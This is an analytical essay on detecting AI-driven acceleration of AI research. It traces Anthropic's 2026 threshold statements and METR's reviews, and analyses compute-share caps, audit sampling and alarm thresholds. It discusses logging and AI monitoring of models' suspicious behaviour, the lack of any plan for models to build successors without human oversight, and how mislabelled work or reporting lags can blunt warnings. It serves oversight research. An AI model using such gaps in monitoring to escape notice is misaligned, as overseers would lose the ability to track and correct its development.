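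### From "less than 2" to "met"

Within about three months in 2026, Anthropic went from ruling out that it had met its threshold to declaring that it had. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares successive versions of the document the company filed to sell shares. The table combines the changes between those versions with statements from Anthropic's other publications and from METR.

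| Date in 2026 | Statement |
|---|---|
| August | Anthropic: AI had sped up progress by a factor of less than 2 as of 15 July |
| Late September | Anthropic: the speed-up was at least 1.5× |
| 26 October | Anthropic: it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | Anthropic: it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR: the July models had plausibly crossed it already |
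| 9 November | Anthropic: its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met it, though this was uncertain |
| 10 November | Anthropic: it had met the threshold, judging by its overall pace and the models it expected |

The statements of 9 and 10 November don't conflict, as Zinner points out. The first covers only Mythos 5.2, while the second relies on Anthropic's expectations for later models.

The August statement could have been more informative. According to Brinsa (2026), *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic's central estimate of its acceleration in the private version of the report was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

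METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) still agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations lean towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July. Cotra thinks it has, based on METR's findings for October. These views may not conflict, since the pace may have risen between July and October.

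No measurement could reliably distinguish 1.97 from 2. The confidence interval on METR's main estimate runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and it doesn't include the uncertainty about which models to compare. Applying a threshold of exactly 2 therefore requires judgement.

Anthropic says much of its evidence "is derived from lagging indicators", so it allows itself to act on what it expects. Acting on expectations can give an earlier warning, but the warning is harder to check. METR saw some of Anthropic's forecasts for future models, and Anthropic redacted them. Zinner notes that Anthropic hasn't said which models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when.

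An earlier review shows what outsiders can find when they get access. Anthropic argued in February 2026 that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research, citing a survey of how staff used them. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. The survey was too small and its questions too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the chance that AI would greatly speed up research before fully automating it, and asked for more leading indicators.

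### What happens at the threshold, and how late

Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. The company plans to log all its critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also plans ambitious security projects, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and published reports on the results. It promises to delay development only in certain circumstances, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. 杨 (2026) reports in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* that the company said it had no plan for safely letting Claude design and build later models without meaningful human oversight, even if this became technically possible.

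Once a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic must give at least one outside reviewer a nearly unredacted risk report whenever the public version leaves out important evidence. The reviewer can then say publicly whether the redactions were reasonable. This gives outsiders a right to check the evidence after Anthropic has decided that the threshold has been crossed, but their review would be more useful before that decision.

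The reporting schedule adds to the delay. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering its models up to a cutoff as much as 30 days earlier. A development the day after that cutoff could take about seven months to appear in the next regular report. If the company were progressing at double its usual pace, it would have made 14 months of ordinary progress by then. Anthropic promises a separate analysis within 30 days if it determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks, but this depends on the company making that determination promptly.

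Even a candid company would need time to detect a change of pace. Suppose it finishes a new model every three months and its index normally rises by 15 points a year, or 3.75 points per model. If the pace doubles, each model gains 7.5 points. If each score has a typical error of 3 points, the difference between two scores has a typical error of about 4.2. After one new model, the extra 3.75 points could easily be noise. After three, the extra gain is 11.25 points, which is hard to dismiss as noise. But three models take nine months, and the research behind the first was done even earlier. A warning based on pace will therefore come after the speed-up has begun, unless it relies on forecasts.

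### A cap on the spending share

On 17 November 2026, Larsen and Dean proposed that AI companies slow down by moving compute away from research that makes models more capable. In their example, a company uses 66% of its compute for capabilities research without this policy and 20% with it. Under the policy, 51% serves customers and the remaining 29% goes to other uses, such as safety research and misuse monitoring.

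The 20% figure is a cap meant to slow progress. Larsen and Dean do not predict that a feedback loop starts above it or that none can run below it. The 66% figure isn't a danger level either, since Dean put OpenAI's 2024 research share at almost the same level, 65%, before AI was doing much of the research.

If total compute stayed fixed, the cap would cut the compute for capabilities research by 70%. If research effort fell in proportion, each doubling of software quality would take 3.3 times as long. But a self-improvement loop that was speeding up before the cap would still speed up, though from a slower starting pace, because the cap would lengthen every doubling by the same factor.

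A cap on the share also doesn't cap the amount. Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year. If a company's compute grew that fast, cutting the research share from 66% to 20% would reduce the amount of research compute for only about ten months. After that, the company could exceed the old amount while still meeting the cap. To hold research compute down for longer, a regulator would have to lower the cap repeatedly or limit total compute as well.

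AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* includes requirements on how companies allocate compute. It says the ideal would be a well-run system that let companies advance when they had a strong case for safety, but raises the concern that such judgements are subjective and give an incompetent or malicious government more room to do harm. IFP, an American policy think tank, suggests setting thresholds for risky kinds of automated research rather than for spending. A company that crossed one would then have an incentive to move resources to serving customers, building applications or making automation safer.

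None of these groups has proposed what spending share should count as a warning of recursive self-improvement. Chan and colleagues recommend tracking two such ratios but don't give warning levels for them.

### How an auditor would check the figure

The proposal is still useful for early warning, because enforcing a cap requires the same figures. Larsen and Dean begin with a database of everything a company's chips do. For each research job, the company records the owner, the type of chip, the chip-hours, the code and data, and links to any AI agent that started the job and any further jobs it started. For each use of a finished model, it records who used which model, how much text the model processed, and, for outside customers, whether the results were later used in training.

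Besides helping with the cap, the links to agents could let an auditor estimate the share of research compute that goes to jobs AI started. This is close to the AI-led share of research compute, but AI may start a job without leading it, since a person may have told the agent exactly what to run. The measure would at least be calculated the same way every time.

Next, the company converts all its chip-hours into a common unit and sorts the work into categories, using both AI and people. Larsen and Dean count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also helps safety. They concede the line is hard to draw, but think its exact position matters less than ensuring that nothing outside the category improves capabilities much.

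Research's measured share of compute can depend on how different chips are converted to a common unit. Suppose a company uses a million H100 chips for research and 400,000 newer chips for customers. Research has 50% of the compute if each newer chip counts as 2.5 H100s, but 42% if each counts as 3.5. Larsen and Dean therefore want companies to publish their conversion ratios.

Idle chips cause a similar problem. In their example, 7% of the compute is idle, including spare machines and new racks that the company hasn't switched on yet. If a large delivery raised that to 20% and the company used its other chips as before, the share for capabilities research would fall from 66% to 57%. An alarm should probably use the share of *active* compute, which wouldn't change.

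The company would publish the results about every two weeks, with its methods, its estimated error and any discrepancies its auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that it had classed as not improving capabilities, chosen in proportion to the compute they used. If misclassified projects used a tenth of the compute in that category, the sample would include at least one of them 96% of the time. If they used only 2%, the chance would be 45%, but six reports with fresh samples would raise it to 97%. Detecting the error would still depend on a reader recognising the misclassified project from its description.

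Finally, a third-party auditor checks the disclosure. Larsen and Dean argue that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a binding limit would give companies a strong reason to evade it by mislabelling work or doing it elsewhere. With additional measures, they think an auditor could limit the error to about 6% even with that incentive. If this means 6% of all compute, a company that reports using 20%, the most the cap allows, could be using 26%, or 30% more than the cap.

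They would first put the disclosure in the safety framework that California's law SB 53 requires, and later move it to financial reports or a regulation with serious penalties. An executive who is liable for a false figure has a reason to check it internally before the company reports it. A company that only had to report its share, without keeping it under a limit, would have less to gain from cheating. But the incentive to cheat would return if governments began to respond to the figure.

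### Setting an alarm level

An invented company shows how good such figures would have to be. It normally uses 60% of its compute for research. The share moves up and down by a typical 4 percentage points (one standard deviation) as training runs start and customers come and go. The audit adds a typical error of 3 points, which would keep 95% of reports within about 6 points of the truth. If the two are independent, they combine to

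√(4² + 3²) = 5 points

Suppose the rise worth detecting is 7 points, the largest in any period of Dean's forecast. The table also includes a 15-point rise for comparison. It assumes that the figures follow a bell curve and that the company reports quarterly.

| Alarm level | False alarm in one quarter | At least one false alarm in a year | Misses a 7-point rise | Misses a 15-point rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
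| 65% | 16% | 50% | 34% | 2% |
| 68% | 5% | 20% | 58% | 8% |
| 70% | 2% | 9% | 73% | 16% |

No threshold works well for detecting the 7-point rise. A 65% threshold would give a false alarm about once every two years, and a 68% threshold would miss most real rises in the quarter they occurred. A threshold would work reasonably well for a 15-point rise, but Dean expected the research share to take more than two years to rise that much, even if AI took over all the research.

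If the alarm level is set so that false alarms occur in 5% of quarters, the alarm misses 60% of 7-point rises. A perfect audit would reduce that only to 46%, because the company's ordinary ups and downs would remain. Reporting every two weeks instead of every quarter would average out random errors, but it would not correct the error from a project that the company puts in the wrong category every time.

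A fixed threshold also has to suit the company. Rough estimates from Anthropic's accounts put research at 90% of its compute in early 2025 and 48% in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic would have exceeded a 70% threshold long before progress accelerated, and fallen below it afterwards.

An alarm based on the rate of change doesn't require one level that fits every company, and classification errors that stay constant don't affect it. But it is noisier, because each comparison uses two uncertain figures. At the invented company, the difference between two quarters has a typical error of about 7 points. Keeping false alarms to 5% would mean setting the threshold at a rise of nearly 12 points in a quarter, which would miss a 7-point rise about three times in four. Comparing each quarter with the average of the previous four would reduce the misses to 65%. Either version could also miss a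 slow climb. A share that rose 2 points a quarter would go from 60% to 76% in two years, but no single quarter's rise would stand out from the noise.

An alarm set to go off when the self-improvement spending share rises 7 points in a quarter would not have gone off at Anthropic until the third quarter of 2026, most of a year after the acceleration began. It may also have been a false alarm because of expensive short-term chips.

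In theory, combining the share with uplift and the pace of progress works better than using the share alone. Suppose each measure independently detects a real feedback loop 60% of the time and gives a false alarm 10% of the time. Requiring all three to agree would cut the false alarm rate to 0.1% but detect only 22% of real loops. Requiring at least two would detect 65% and give a false alarm 2.8% of the time.

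The measures aren't independent, because a very large training run raises research spending and then produces a better model, as Google DeepMind says happened with Gemini 4 Argon. If such a run sets off both the share and pace measures in 5% of periods, the two-measure alarm would go off falsely in nearly 8% of periods. To guard against this, uplift would have to be one of the two measures, but companies still estimate uplift partly by asking their staff how much faster they feel they work.

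For Anthropic, an alarm that required two of the three measures would have had to rely on uplift and pace, because the estimated research share was falling while both of those were rising. An alarm that required all three would not have gone off before the third quarter of 2026.

Spending figures could be more useful for explaining a warning than for triggering one. Applying Anthropic's threshold requires judging whether automation or extra compute caused the doubling, and Anthropic redacted some of the evidence that METR used to weigh those explanations.

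If progress doubled while research compute stayed on its old trend, extra chips could not explain it, and the case for automation would be stronger. If research compute had also doubled relative to its trend, Tadepalli's explanation would deserve more weight. Outsiders can't distinguish these cases from the share alone. They would have to multiply it by the company's total compute to find its research compute, so a disclosure like the one Larsen and Dean propose would need to include that total too.
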